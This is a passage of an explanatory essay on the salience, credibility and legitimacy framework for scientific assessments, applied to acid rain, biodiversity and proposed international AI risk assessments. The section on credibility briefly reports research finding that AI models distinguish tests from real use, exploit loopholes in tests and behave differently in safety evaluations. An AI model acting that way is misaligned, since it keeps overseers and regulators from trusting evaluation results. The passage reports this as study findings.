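Heink and colleagues argued in 2015 that authors define salience, credibility and legitimacy differently, so their findings may only appear to conflict. Some differences are harmless, as when authors write "relevance" for salience and shorten the set to CRELE, which many do. Differences matter more when they change which quality a complaint counts against. For example, i2Insights' *Is it legitimate for transdisciplinary research to set out to change society?* calls salience "practical legitimacy". If farmers say that a report ignored their problems, one researcher might record low salience and another low legitimacy.

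Cash and colleagues warned that opening up an assessment to more participants can make it look political and reduce its credibility. In *From regional climate models to usable information*, the philosopher Julie Jebeile argues that climate modellers can maximise legitimacy without affecting credibility. Both can be right, because Jebeile uses "credibility" to mean what philosophers would call reliability. If a climate service lets ski resorts and farmers help choose which results it publishes, its snowfall projections are no less reliable, but a reader who distrusts ski resorts may believe them less.

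The meaning of legitimacy can shift even within a single study. *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy* (Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues, 2013) examines organisations and projects that connect biodiversity science with policy. It reports that a consensus rule, which lets any participant block a text, can raise legitimacy by encouraging participants to support the result, and that dropping the rule can also raise legitimacy by letting assessors explore more divergent views. The paper calls the relationship ambiguous, but much of the ambiguity disappears if we separate the consent of governments from the inclusion of dissenters.

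It is also unclear how simplification affects credibility. Sarkki and colleagues cite Girod and others, who argue that the IPCC's emission scenarios would be more credible if they were fewer and simpler. Yet several of Sarkki and colleagues' examples concern simple messages that lost credibility by leaving out uncertainty. The effect may depend on who is judging, since scientists notice what a summary omits, while outsiders notice whether it makes sense.

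Jebeile sorts out such cases by treating credibility as a matter of knowledge, salience as a matter of usefulness, and legitimacy as a matter of ethics, in particular whether the information favours values that its users don't share. This makes the terms easier to tell apart, but credibility then depends on whether an assessment is sound rather than on whether its users believe it is. The managers found the northern cod estimates credible, but the estimates were wrong, and that error alone can't explain why the managers used them. The ambiguity doesn't refute the framework, but nobody can count studies as support for it without checking who judged what in each one.

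### What policy makers say they want

Dunn and Laing (2017), in *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, object that the three qualities mainly reflect scientists' views. In more than seventy interviews with policy makers in the urban water sector, they found that the qualities poorly predicted the policy makers' concerns. They propose four other criteria: applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility.

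If we take the four words in their ordinary senses, the older framework already covers most of the new list:

| New criterion | Where it fits among the three qualities |
|---|---|
| Applicability | Salience, since the assessment must bear on the user's choices |
| Timing | Salience, since the assessment must arrive in time to matter |
| Accessibility | Salience, if we follow Jebeile and require that users can understand the information without extra effort |
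| Comprehensiveness | Salience if the gap concerns the user's decision, credibility if it makes the findings wrong, legitimacy if it leaves out somebody's concerns |

Dunn and Laing acknowledge that their list in effect gives relevance "double-billing". Sarkki and colleagues had already grouped three of its four ideas under relevance, describing relevant outputs as timely, accessible and comprehensive.

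The more serious challenge is that the policy makers gave credibility and legitimacy much lower priority. But people often don't mention a requirement that is usually met. Someone choosing a restaurant talks about the menu and the price, and rarely adds that the food should be safe to eat. Officials who mostly receive reports from established research bodies may likewise take credibility for granted. This is consistent with the threshold claim, because a quality can be necessary and still attract little attention once it is high enough. However, officials would also say little about credibility if they didn't care about it. To tell which explanation is right, an interviewer would have to ask officials about reports they had distrusted and whether they used them anyway.

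One participant in Sarkki and colleagues' workshops said that politicians are interested in "facts that support their views". Another weakness of interviews is that few officials would say this about themselves to a researcher.

In *What use is CRELE?*, a reply to Dunn and Laing in the same journal, Tangney (2017) argues that they repeat some common confusions about the three qualities and don't address ambiguities in the framework itself. Tangney thinks the kind of evidence they collected shouldn't alone determine a framework's worth, and that adopting their list instead would be dangerous. A lobbyist's briefing, for example, can be applicable, comprehensive, timely and easy to read, and still be false. Tangney concludes that the older framework is flawed but at least points to appropriate priorities for using evidence in public decisions.

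This defends the three qualities as standards, but the Harvard researchers also predicted what users will ignore. If officials would happily rely on the lobbyist's briefing, that prediction may be wrong even if the standards are good. Dunn and Laing's evidence is a reason to doubt the prediction for urban water, but it is less informative about other fields. In the 15 cases that Posner and colleagues compared, legitimacy was the quality most often associated with impact. Treaty negotiators usually need the consent of people who distrust them, which a city water department may seldom need. Dunn and Laing's interviews do give organisers a good reason to break salience into parts, because a report can address the right question and still be late or unreadable.

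### Time and repeated exchange

Sarkki and colleagues think the framework's trade-offs are too abstract to guide someone running an assessment. In 2011 they held two workshops and eight interviews. Scientists filled 19 of the 30 places, and policy makers filled the other 11. They asked participants for stories of success and failure, then looked for times when people had to choose between two things they wanted.

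Critics say the framework leaves out working time. Research institutions reward scientists for academic papers, so assessments often depend on goodwill. One interviewee described the UK National Ecosystem Assessment as a two-year process in which the volunteers were exhausted after 13 months. Some policy makers struggle to get permission to travel to scientific meetings, which can look like time away from proper work. Those who want promotion also change posts often to gain experience of many issues, so an official who has learned to trust the assessors may have left before the report appears.

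Organisers must also choose between a clear message and a full account of the uncertainty. A scientist who worked on the third *Global Biodiversity Outlook*, a report for the biodiversity treaty, said that the summary left out the uncertainties in its extinction scenarios, although the scientists considered them a key finding. Clear statements about tipping points made the problem more concrete for delegates. But one policy maker called it naive to think that officials can't handle ambiguity, and said that results presented as absolute truth are harder to work with because an official can only follow the advice or ignore it.

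Producing an assessment faster leaves less time to check it. A policy maker told the researchers that officials "cannot wait for three years" for peer-reviewed papers. But when a 2007 IPCC report included an unjustified projection that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, the panel's opponents used the mistake to attack its review process.

Assessors also have to decide how far to let governments choose their questions. They may miss new problems if they answer only what governments ask. But when assessors choose the questions themselves, governments can ignore the answers, as an interviewee said they could with the *Global Biodiversity Outlook* because "they did not ask for it". A formal request makes an assessment harder to ignore, but it probably also brings tighter political control.

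The right choice between simple and cautious messages can change during a project. The Economics of Ecosystems and Biodiversity, an international study of what nature is worth, came under pressure to produce figures in euros before the 2009 climate conference in Copenhagen. Its simple early messages gave its scientists a stronger position with policy makers, which allowed them to be more cautious later. A single rating of the study's credibility would not have shown this change.

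In *Adding 'iterativity' to the credibility, relevance, legitimacy*, Sarkki, Tinch and colleagues (2015) proposed a fourth quality, iterativity, which they define as continuing exchange, in several directions, between science, policy and society. They point out that organisers can work to improve the other three qualities and still have no impact, or find that people dismiss the result as irrelevant, unsound or unfair.

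The Harvard researchers had already found that the process around an assessment mattered more than the report, and they listed provision for learning among the institutional features that affect users' judgements. A good reason to keep it there is that salience, credibility and legitimacy are judgements users make, whereas exchange is something organisers arrange, and an outsider can count the meetings. If repeated meetings work by convincing users that an assessment is relevant, sound and fair, they are a cause of the three qualities and don't need a separate threshold. A separate threshold would also imply that a one-off report can't have influence, but the Lawton Review of England's wildlife sites appears to have had some.

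More exchange can do harm. *Implementing post-normal science with or for EU policy actors* (2023) describes workshops in which researchers showed draft results to participants from European Union policy making and asked them to help improve the results. The researchers thought the results may have seemed less credible because the participants weren't used to seeing drafts, the methods were unfamiliar and the presentations were short. Sarkki and colleagues are right that anyone who measures the three qualities should do so more than once, but that is a point about method and doesn't require a fourth quality.

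### Can organisers design the qualities in?

Much of the project's practical advice rests on the assumption that a competent organiser can raise salience, credibility and legitimacy by choosing the right participants and rules. Sheila Jasanoff and other scholars of science and society question that assumption. They argue that people make knowledge and political order in the same process, which they call co-production. On this view, an assessment helps to create a society's institutions and standards of proof, which are not already settled when it begins.

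Early acid rain assessments, for example, helped set the standard by which officials judged later ones. Scientists counted sulphur by country, which suited a treaty between governments. The treaty then gave scientists more national data and more reason to keep counting that way. Once governments adopted critical loads, anyone hoping to advise them had to use critical loads too.

This is a problem for an organiser who wants to find out what users consider credible and fair and then provide it. The assessment may change what they consider credible, or create new users, as it did when ministries hired experts to draw the maps. Williams (2019) cites Jasanoff's related warning that strategies badly underestimate politics when they assume facts translate easily into political decisions.

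The project's researchers accepted part of this argument, since Cash and colleagues treated the three qualities as users' judgements and recognised that the minimums change. But the threshold rule tests whether an assessment meets the user's standards at a given moment, while Jasanoff's approach also covers where those standards came from and who had the power to set them.

The shared term "co-production" hides this disagreement. Cash and Belloy (2020) describe their model as relying on the co-production of knowledge across boundaries, meaning that scientists and users work together, which an organiser can plan. *The emerging institutionalisation of knowledge co-production in sustainability research* (2025) distinguishes such cooperation as a tool for tackling complex problems from cooperation as a democratic process. Jasanoff's claim is broader than either and applies even to a scientist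 working alone, who must still decide whether to count emissions by country, company or person.

Co-production can't be used to predict which of two reports an official will use next year, whereas the threshold rule at least rules some reports out. Over a few years, users' standards may be stable enough for design choices to make a predictable difference, as the local well measurements probably did in Nebraska. The objection is much stronger over a decade or more, the timescale on which the project looked for influence. The project counted changes in beliefs and institutions as effects of an assessment, but those beliefs and institutions also shape how people judge it, so researchers can't simply treat users' judgements as the cause and changes in the issue domain as the effect.

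### Interests, values and organised attacks

An assessment can be salient, credible and legitimate and still fail to influence a decision because stronger interests prevail. The threshold claim allows for this, but the framework then leaves out much of what shapes decisions. *Political enablers of ambitious climate policies* (2025) sorts the conditions that help such policies into six broad categories, and the link between science and policy is only one of them.

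Sarkki and colleagues give an example from fisheries. Scientists have offered policy makers a range of options, and policy makers have often chosen the most optimistic one or gone beyond it. Many fish stocks were seriously depleted, and fisheries science lost credibility. The science had little influence on catches before it lost credibility, but someone who surveyed users afterwards might conclude that low credibility had caused the lack of influence.

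People can also use power where an assessor won't see it. *Beyond evidence* (2025), a study of health policy in Kenya, uses John Gaventa's scheme, which separates visible power from hidden power, which people exercise behind the scenes, and invisible power, which shapes beliefs. The scheme also distinguishes closed spaces from those that people enter by invitation or claim for themselves. An assessment panel may include every affected group while a few officials make the decision in a closed meeting. The project's idea of legitimacy covers how assessors produced the assessment, so it would not cover the unfairness of that meeting.

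Cash and Belloy asked whether the framework still works under four newer pressures: the need to connect local and global levels, demands for equity, digital technology and what they call a "post-truth world". They tentatively concluded that it remains useful. The reviews published alongside their article were more critical. One reviewer said the draft could read as an "uncritical reconfirmation" of the framework, and that more powerful people at higher levels still obstruct well-run local processes. Another doubted that more formal norms for establishing credibility would help when communities can disregard data that others consider critical. Cash and Belloy acknowledged the critiques, extended the article before publication and added outlines for further research, including comparative case studies. Such studies would again face the original project's difficulties in separating causes from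 effects.

The first reviewer also objected that the draft discussed post-truth politics only as a problem of credibility and left out the undisclosed money behind many attacks on science. Suppose an assessment finds that a solvent harms factory workers, and the manufacturer secretly pays for reports that dispute it. If the workers then lose trust in the assessment, a researcher applying the framework will correctly record low credibility. But the usual remedies, such as more eminent authors or another round of peer review, would address a weakness the assessment never had. Revealing who paid for the attack might help more, although the reviewer suspected that openness alone doesn't win people over.

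Salience also invites attacks on an assessment's credibility. A company has no reason to discredit a report that doesn't threaten its interests, and the IPCC's opponents would have had little reason to focus on one wrong projection about glaciers if governments had been ignoring the panel.

Differences in values can limit how well an assessment's design works, even when everyone is honest. Oliver and Pearce, in *Under what conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking?*, accept that perceived salience, credibility and legitimacy determine whether people use evidence. They add that beliefs and values shape which problems people see and which evidence they consider relevant. If two groups' values are far enough apart, it may be impossible for any assessment to be salient, credible and legitimate enough for both.

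A decision driven by values isn't always a failure, either. The same reviewer reminded Cash and Belloy that politics has always driven decisions and that this is quite appropriate in a democracy. A legislator can read a relevant, sound and fair assessment of acid rain, believe all of it, and still vote to keep a power station open because the town needs the jobs. Better boundary work wouldn't change that vote, and it isn't obvious that it should.

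The framework is most useful for finding faults that assessors can correct themselves. But users may also lose trust in an assessment because of a campaign to discredit it. To tell the two causes apart, a researcher would need to know whether trust fell before or after the campaign began, and whether the critics objected to anything the assessors could have changed.

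## What makes advanced AI risk hard to assess, and which designs have been proposed?

The risks of advanced AI are harder to assess than those of acid rain were. AI systems change within months, while the damage from acid rain was expected to take decades. Acid rain assessors could measure sulphur themselves, but AI systems belong to companies that needn't share what they know about them. Governments also disagree about which AI problem deserves attention first.

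### Salience: how quickly a report goes out of date

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks.

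At one doubling every 3.6 months, the length of tasks that AI systems can manage grows about tenfold in a year (12 ÷ 3.6 = 3.33 doublings, and 2^3.33 ≈ 10). An official who reads an annual report just before the next one appears may therefore be reading about systems that could manage tasks only a tenth as long as the latest ones can.

An IPCC assessment usually takes five to seven years, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). If the trend continued for five years, the length of the tasks AI models can manage would double almost 17 times, or grow about 100,000-fold. A model that now manages a task that takes a person one hour would then manage one that takes 50 working years. This is not a forecast, since the trend may not last. But governments that agreed on a report's outline at the start of such a cycle could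 hardly guess which questions would matter at the end.

Progress in real work may be slower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's results with the lengths of tasks that models complete inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. Slower progress would reduce the problem, but even if the length of real tasks doubled only once a year, it would still grow 32-fold during a five-year cycle.

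Even a recent report can quickly become outdated. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. At METR's rate of doubling, that length would grow to nearly three hours by November.

Other findings last longer. Findings about how airlines report near misses, for example, will be about as useful next year as they are now. Assessors could update the chapters on capabilities often and the rest less often.

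### Credibility: evidence that outsiders can't check

Companies hold much of the best evidence on advanced AI, such as their own test results and records of how people use their models. Outsiders who are given access to this evidence may still be unable to publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

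METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. But it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't check which interpretation is best, so they have to judge by METR's record and the terms of its access.

Pouget and colleagues point out that AI researchers often release important work without peer review because the field moves fast. Assessors must therefore either wait for peer review and use old evidence or vet every source themselves.

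Tests of AI models are also becoming harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared safety tests with similar situations in real use. All six models they studied behaved worse in the tests, although a model that suspects a test might be expected to behave better than usual.

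Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference to the results, but telling it the test's purpose did, and correct and incorrect explanations moved the results in opposite directions. The error depends on how the model interprets the test's purpose, so an assessor can't correct the scores by a fixed amount. Hsu and Arnesen published the work on OpenAI's research blog, and the company has an interest in the finding that models behave better in use than in tests. Still, the experiment is a good reason to doubt simple readings of test scores, including reassuring ones.

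Even with better data, assessors would lack an agreed way to turn it into an estimate of risk. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident by breaking it into the failures it requires. Suppose a reactor overheats only if its main pump and its backup both fail, and that these failures are independent, with chances of 1 in 100 and 1 in 50. The chance that both fail is 1 in 5,000. This method works because engineers can list the parts and how each might fail, but nobody can make such a list for an AI system that performs almost any task in almost any setting.

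The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" methods to model the most serious risks, but it doesn't define which methods qualify. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that there is no consensus on this. It compares two leading approaches. In one, analysts estimate the likelihood and harm of particular scenarios. In the other, they build a network of linked probabilities that they can update as evidence arrives. If the two approaches produce different estimates, a sceptical official has no accepted standard for choosing between them.

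### Legitimacy: whose problem comes first?

Some governments worry most about catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon. Others worry more about the harm AI already does, or about getting access to AI at all.

Pouget and colleagues expect an assessment covering only the risks of advanced AI to frustrate countries that mainly fear missing its economic benefits, including many low-income countries but also China and France. It would also leave out facial recognition and the algorithms that recommend posts and videos, which already have large effects. But if assessors broaden the scope, governments that want to discuss catastrophic risk may think other governments have diluted the assessment.

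Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In a foreword to their report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that safety for India and the Global South also depends on fair access to computing power and data. An assessment that covers only how to restrain powerful models may seem to such a government to address exporters' concerns rather than its own, as the biosafety proposals did to developing countries.

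Priorities can also change within one government. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) contrasts speeches by two American vice presidents at international AI summits. In 2023 Kamala Harris wanted governments to address the full range of AI risks, including threats to humanity as a whole. In 2025 J.D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Assessors who had chosen their scope to suit Harris's speech would have had to defend it to an administration that agreed with Vance's.

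Involving AI companies could help fill gaps in the data, but it can make the process look less fair. In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a United Nations University policy brief, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) note that earlier scientific panels mostly dealt with academic or public research and have not fully faced the conflicts of interest that arise when companies do most of the innovation.

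### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues explain that governments face an evidence dilemma. Those that act on AI risks before the evidence is clear may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait may act too late and leave people exposed to serious harm.

Suppose a safeguard costs 10 and fully prevents a harm that would cost 100. A government thinks there is a 15% chance that the danger is real. Acting now costs 10. If the government waits a year, it will know for certain whether the danger is real, but a real danger has a 40% chance of causing the harm before then. The expected cost of waiting is 0.15 × (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10) = 6.9, so waiting is cheaper. If that 40% chance were 80%, the expected cost of waiting would rise to 0.15 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10) = 12.3, and the government should act now.

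The government has the same opinion in both cases about whether the danger is real, but its best choice changes because the harm is more likely to arrive before the evidence. Real governments don't know any of these numbers, and they can't be sure the safeguard works. People with an interest in delay can also exploit the uncertainty, as tobacco companies did when they used inconclusive studies to delay regulation.

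Governments don't have to wait passively, though. AI policy researchers have proposed several ways to produce evidence sooner:

- Governments can encourage companies to let outsiders test models before release. The testers should disclose who paid them, how much time and access they had, and whether they were free to publish unfavourable results.
- They can require companies to tell the public, as well as officials, more about their safety practices.
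- They can collect reports of harm after release, as some already do for cyberattacks.
- They can protect researchers who test a model's safeguards in good faith. Such tests often break the company's terms of service, so the researchers risk losing access or facing legal action.

Governments can also agree in advance what they will do if certain evidence appears. One government may expect AI to give novices serious help with biological weapons next year, while another doubts it ever will. Both can still agree that if tests show a model can give such help, its developer must add specific safeguards before release. This is easier than agreeing on a forecast, but it depends on tests that both governments trust.

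Someone also has to decide which evidence is credible. Health researchers have formal grading systems for this. Bommasani notes that the International AI Safety Report instead relies on its writers' own judgement of a source's originality, impact and openness about its methods and limits. This lets the writers use recent work that hasn't been peer reviewed, but readers have to trust them more.

### Government approval, as in the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart

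The best-known model is the IPCC, where 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. According to Bommasani, the scientists can veto any change that doesn't reflect the science. A government that has argued over every sentence will find it hard to disown the summary later, which helps explain why climate negotiators accept it as common ground.

The procedure is slow, and critics have accused the panel of making overly optimistic predictions to reach a compromise. Another criticism is that seeking consensus draws attention to expected outcomes, on which scientists can agree, and away from extreme ones. Suppose eight of ten experts put the chance of a disaster at 1% and two put it at 20%. All ten may accept the word "unlikely", but an official who reads only that word won't learn that two of them think the chance is one in five.

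The IPCC reduces this problem by tying its terms to probability ranges and describing other interpretations when experts disagree. It would matter more for AI because, as Bommasani observes, experts disagree most about the extreme risks.

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), founded in 2012, uses a more flexible version of the procedure. Its member governments help decide what each assessment will cover and approve the summary, though Pouget and colleagues say they typically do so in less detail than the IPCC's members. The platform sets up expert groups as needed, and they can use Indigenous and local knowledge, government reports and other work that hasn't been peer reviewed. AI assessors would need similar freedom to use company documents. Pouget and colleagues think the platform lost some consistency and policy relevance in exchange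 for this flexibility. Velasco and colleagues add that its experts have the harder job of reconciling different kinds of knowledge.

Governments could have even less control. The UN's committee on the effects of atomic radiation, founded in 1955, takes data and comments from governments but doesn't need their approval to publish. Pouget and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because the committee deals with a fairly stable science, avoids the economic benefits of the technology and has only 31 member countries.

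Between 2005 and 2008, more than 400 experts took part in an international assessment of agricultural science that criticised industrial farming. Velasco and colleagues report that several major countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia, rejected the assessment.

### Two reports instead of one

Pouget and colleagues argue that no single process can meet all these demands. Their proposal came out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative held in July 2024, while governments were still negotiating whether to set up a UN panel on AI.

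One proposal combines two reports. The UN would run one roughly as the IPCC runs its assessments, with governments and scientists writing it together over several years. It would cover the benefits of AI as well as the risks. Independent scientists would write the other at least once a year, only on the risks of advanced AI, and governments would do little more than endorse the questions. The UN report would be slower and somewhat less scientifically independent, while the independent report would be narrower and lack much of the political support that comes from involving governments.

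The independent report would need a permanent host. Pouget and colleagues consider three candidates, each with a serious weakness. National AI safety institutes have the technical knowledge but exist in few countries. The OECD produces annual reports reliably but has a reputation as a club of rich nations. The International Science Council, an association of scientific bodies, is more inclusive but depends on funding for each project.

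This division may be a problem under the Harvard project's threshold rule, because a strength in one report doesn't make up for a weakness in the other. A foreign ministry that finds the annual report unfair and the UN report out of date may use neither. The plan works better if each report has its own audience, or if the UN's writers take technical findings from the annual report and governments accept them in that form. Pouget and colleagues suggest a formal agreement for such exchange, but they warn the UN's writers not to depend on the annual report alone, because countries that had little part in it might reject the result.

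The International AI Safety Report has continued, and in 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a panel of independent experts that also reports annually. These are not the two reports that Pouget and colleagues proposed, and neither gives governments the role in drafting that was supposed to win their support.

### A council of states that can amend the text

Before the General Assembly settled the UN panel's terms, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) sought to combine scientific independence and political support in one body in their *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. Trager had also helped convene the 2024 workshop. A UN draft of March 2025 proposed an expert committee of 20 and an advisory committee of 40 people serving in a personal capacity. Morse and colleagues wanted to replace those 40 people with 40 states that the General Assembly would elect for three-year terms.

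The process would run as follows:

1. The council of states approves 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government.
2. Those experts appoint four working groups, on capabilities and risks, effects on society, access to AI, and sustainable development. Up to three members of each group may have ties to industry.
3. Each group reports every six months. The expert committee uses these reports to draft an annual report that includes every credible position on a disputed question.
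4. Any state on the council can add a footnote of dissent. To change the text itself, the council needs a two-thirds vote. It also needs two-thirds to approve the final report if it can't reach consensus.

With 40 members, a two-thirds vote requires at least 27 states. No single government could rewrite a finding or block the report, although 14 together could block an amendment or the whole report. Voting would be much faster than persuading 195 governments to accept every line. Half-yearly updates would also help the report keep up with AI progress, because at METR's rate task lengths grow about threefold in six months, compared with tenfold in a year.

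The four subjects would give countries with different priorities at least one that matters to them. But unlike in the IPCC, 27 states that dislike a finding could overrule the experts, who have no veto. Readers who learned that this had happened even once might doubt the rest of the text. States that lose a vote could record their dissent, but a report in which the United States or China disputes the main findings would be a poor basis for cooperation between them. More than 150 UN members would also have no seat at any one time.

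The General Assembly kept the idea of an annual report but did not create the council. It left the report to independent experts.

### A consensus process run by scientists

Bommasani distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it, and forming a scientific consensus about what it means. In this account, the International AI Safety Report synthesises evidence well, but there is no established process for forming a consensus. Bommasani wants to give that job to NeurIPS, a leading annual conference of AI researchers that more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024.

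The proposal starts with inexpensive trials. The conference could set up a permanent working group, invite papers that test how much researchers agree, and hold debates with surveys before and after. Bommasani suggests two topics on which lawmakers already need technical advice.

One question is which tests of AI models count as state of the art. Another is which models a law should cover. Lawmakers have often set a threshold for the computing power used to train a model, such as the 10²⁶ operations in a US executive order under President Biden. Some researchers support such thresholds, some consider them a poor guide to risk, and others would use them only alongside other measures.

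Many researchers may think that a scientific conference should stay out of policy, or that they disagree with each other too much to reach a consensus. Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed strongly at first, and that people who dispute the size of a risk can still agree on how to measure it. This reply is more convincing for the choice of tests than for the likelihood of catastrophe, which researchers may still dispute for years even with better measurements.

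Bommasani calls a process legitimate if its participants are scientists and other scientists can easily join. Under the Harvard definition, a process that satisfied every researcher at the conference could still seem unfair, and therefore illegitimate, to a government whose citizens couldn't get visas or whose concerns were not on the programme. AI companies also help to fund the conference and have a large presence there. Bommasani thinks the organisers can manage the conflicts of interest, as they do in peer review, but a suspicious official has little reason to assume this.

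Bommasani wrote the proposal before the UN panel existed. In a later footnote, Bommasani leaves the panel aside because its function was still unclear and remarks by President Trump in September 2025 might have jeopardized its role. Bommasani also disagrees with Pouget and colleagues, the Carnegie and Oxford group, about how many processes there should be. They want several that complement each other, whereas Bommasani warns that parallel attempts to form a consensus can fragment it.

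### What each design gives up

Morse and colleagues discuss credibility and legitimacy without citing the Harvard project, as do Velasco and colleagues. Pouget and colleagues describe similar tensions in their own terms, and Bommasani uses different definitions. The judgements in this table, which apply the Harvard definitions to their designs, are untested inferences about how users might react.

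| Design | Salience | Credibility | Legitimacy | Most suitable audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC-style approval | Too slow for changing capabilities | Scientists can veto errors, but compromise may soften findings | High for governments, which all have a say | Treaty negotiators |
| IPBES-style approval | Governments help choose the questions | Uses more kinds of evidence, which are harder to reconcile | High, with room for local knowledge | Governments and affected communities |
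| Carnegie and Oxford: UN report | Broad, but takes years | Open to political pressure | High for governments | Foreign ministries |
| Carnegie and Oxford: independent report | Annual and detailed, but narrow | High for specialists | Lower for countries with little part in it | Regulators and safety institutes |
| Council of 40 states | Annual, with half-yearly updates | Falls if states overrule experts | High for council members, lower for others | UN delegations |
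| NeurIPS process | Answers technical questions that lawmakers face | High for researchers, though company funding may worry others | Low for governments and citizens without a seat | Officials who write technical rules |

The independent report or the NeurIPS process could suit a small technical agency. Governments that want a treaty have more reason to accept the delays of joint approval, at least on questions that change slowly.

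None of these designs alone would give assessors a right to see companies' data. Morse and colleagues hope that regular meetings with an industry advisory council would make companies more willing to share it. Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries, possibly the national safety institutes, could combine and anonymise sensitive data before publishing it. They also mention reporting requirements and legal protection as ways to encourage companies to provide accurate information. Assessors can't impose either, so governments would have to legislate before much of the evidence was available.

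## How does the International AI Safety Report meet the three tests?

In November 2023, governments at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, agreed to support a shared scientific report on advanced AI. The UK, which hosted the summit, commissioned Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal to chair it. Bengio won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for research behind modern AI, and has become one of the best-known scientists to warn of its dangers. The project has produced three reports and two shorter updates:

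| Publication | Date | Occasion or subject |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Seoul summit |
| First full edition | January 2025 | Paris summit |
| First key update | October 2025 | New capabilities and what they imply for risk |
| Second key update | November 2025 | Safeguards and risk management |
| Second full edition | February 2026 | New Delhi summit |

The link to summits helps salience because ministers receive each report around the time they meet. But the first full edition was partly out of date when it appeared. Its writers finished on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI announced much better test results from a new model, o3, before publication on 29 January. In a note added to *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) warned that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments. He admitted that o3 had made a breakthrough on a reasoning test,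 one that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. With the two updates in autumn 2025, governments didn't have to wait a full year for the next correction.

### The chair has the last word

The rules appear in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Officials said the IPCC had inspired them, but they leave out the IPCC's best-known feature, since governments advise on the text and do not approve it. The process works roughly as follows:

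1. The countries invited to Bletchley each nominate a member of an advisory panel, as do the EU, the OECD and the UN.
2. Bengio appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers.
3. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups then review a combined draft.
4. Bengio tries to get the panel to agree, and settles whatever it can't.
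5. Panel members who still disagree can record their view in a footnote or an appendix.

Bengio also has the final say on scope and wording, so he could keep a sentence even if every panel member objected to it. The rules allow sources without peer review and forbid policy recommendations. They formally covered only the interim report and the first full edition, but in the 2026 edition the writers still made the decisions, with advice from reviewers.

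This makes the report much faster than an IPCC assessment and protects its findings from bargaining, but it leaves governments freer to disown them.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024) includes two dissenting notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish panel member. Seoighe supported the project and had called it crucial to avoiding a late rush to regulate in an interview for Business Post's *UK-led AI risk report will avoid 'late scramble' on safety*. But he found the interim report's tone "excessively negative" and feared it would make humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, which could undermine its impact on policymakers. He also asked for more on education, democracy and regulation, and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

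Seoighe's complaint about tone concerns salience more than credibility. He didn't call any finding false, but an official who concludes that nothing will help has no reason to use the report to decide what to do.

The notes show that a panel member could object publicly and stay on the panel, as Seoighe did for the next edition. Yet he was the only one of 32 members who objected this way. The others may have agreed with the text, or they may have thought a note at the back wasn't worth a public disagreement. Neither full edition has a separate section for differing views.

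### From a broad report to "emerging risks"

For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They still covered cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and effects on jobs, and added a section on human autonomy. They dropped the sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research.

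Bengio justified the narrower scope by saying that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high and that the UN's new scientific panel could deal with the broader concerns. The Bletchley Declaration supports either scope, because it singled out risks at the frontier but also mentioned human rights, fairness and privacy.

The main text shrank from about 214 pages to 146, though the layouts differ. The change seems to have made the report shorter as well as more focused, which suits a safety institute deciding which dangerous capabilities to test for. The team also used forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to give officials specific scenarios for 2030 instead of a general statement that the future is uncertain.

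Other readers lost material they had been promised or had asked for. In 2024 Bengio said he wanted the next report to cover the global AI divide in more detail. The 2025 edition had a separate section on the research divide, but the 2026 edition does not. Seoighe's request for more on human rights also became less likely to be met. A government that wants both kinds of analysis now has to trust two bodies, much as it would have under the Carnegie and Oxford proposal for two reports.

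### Governments on the panel, and the one that left

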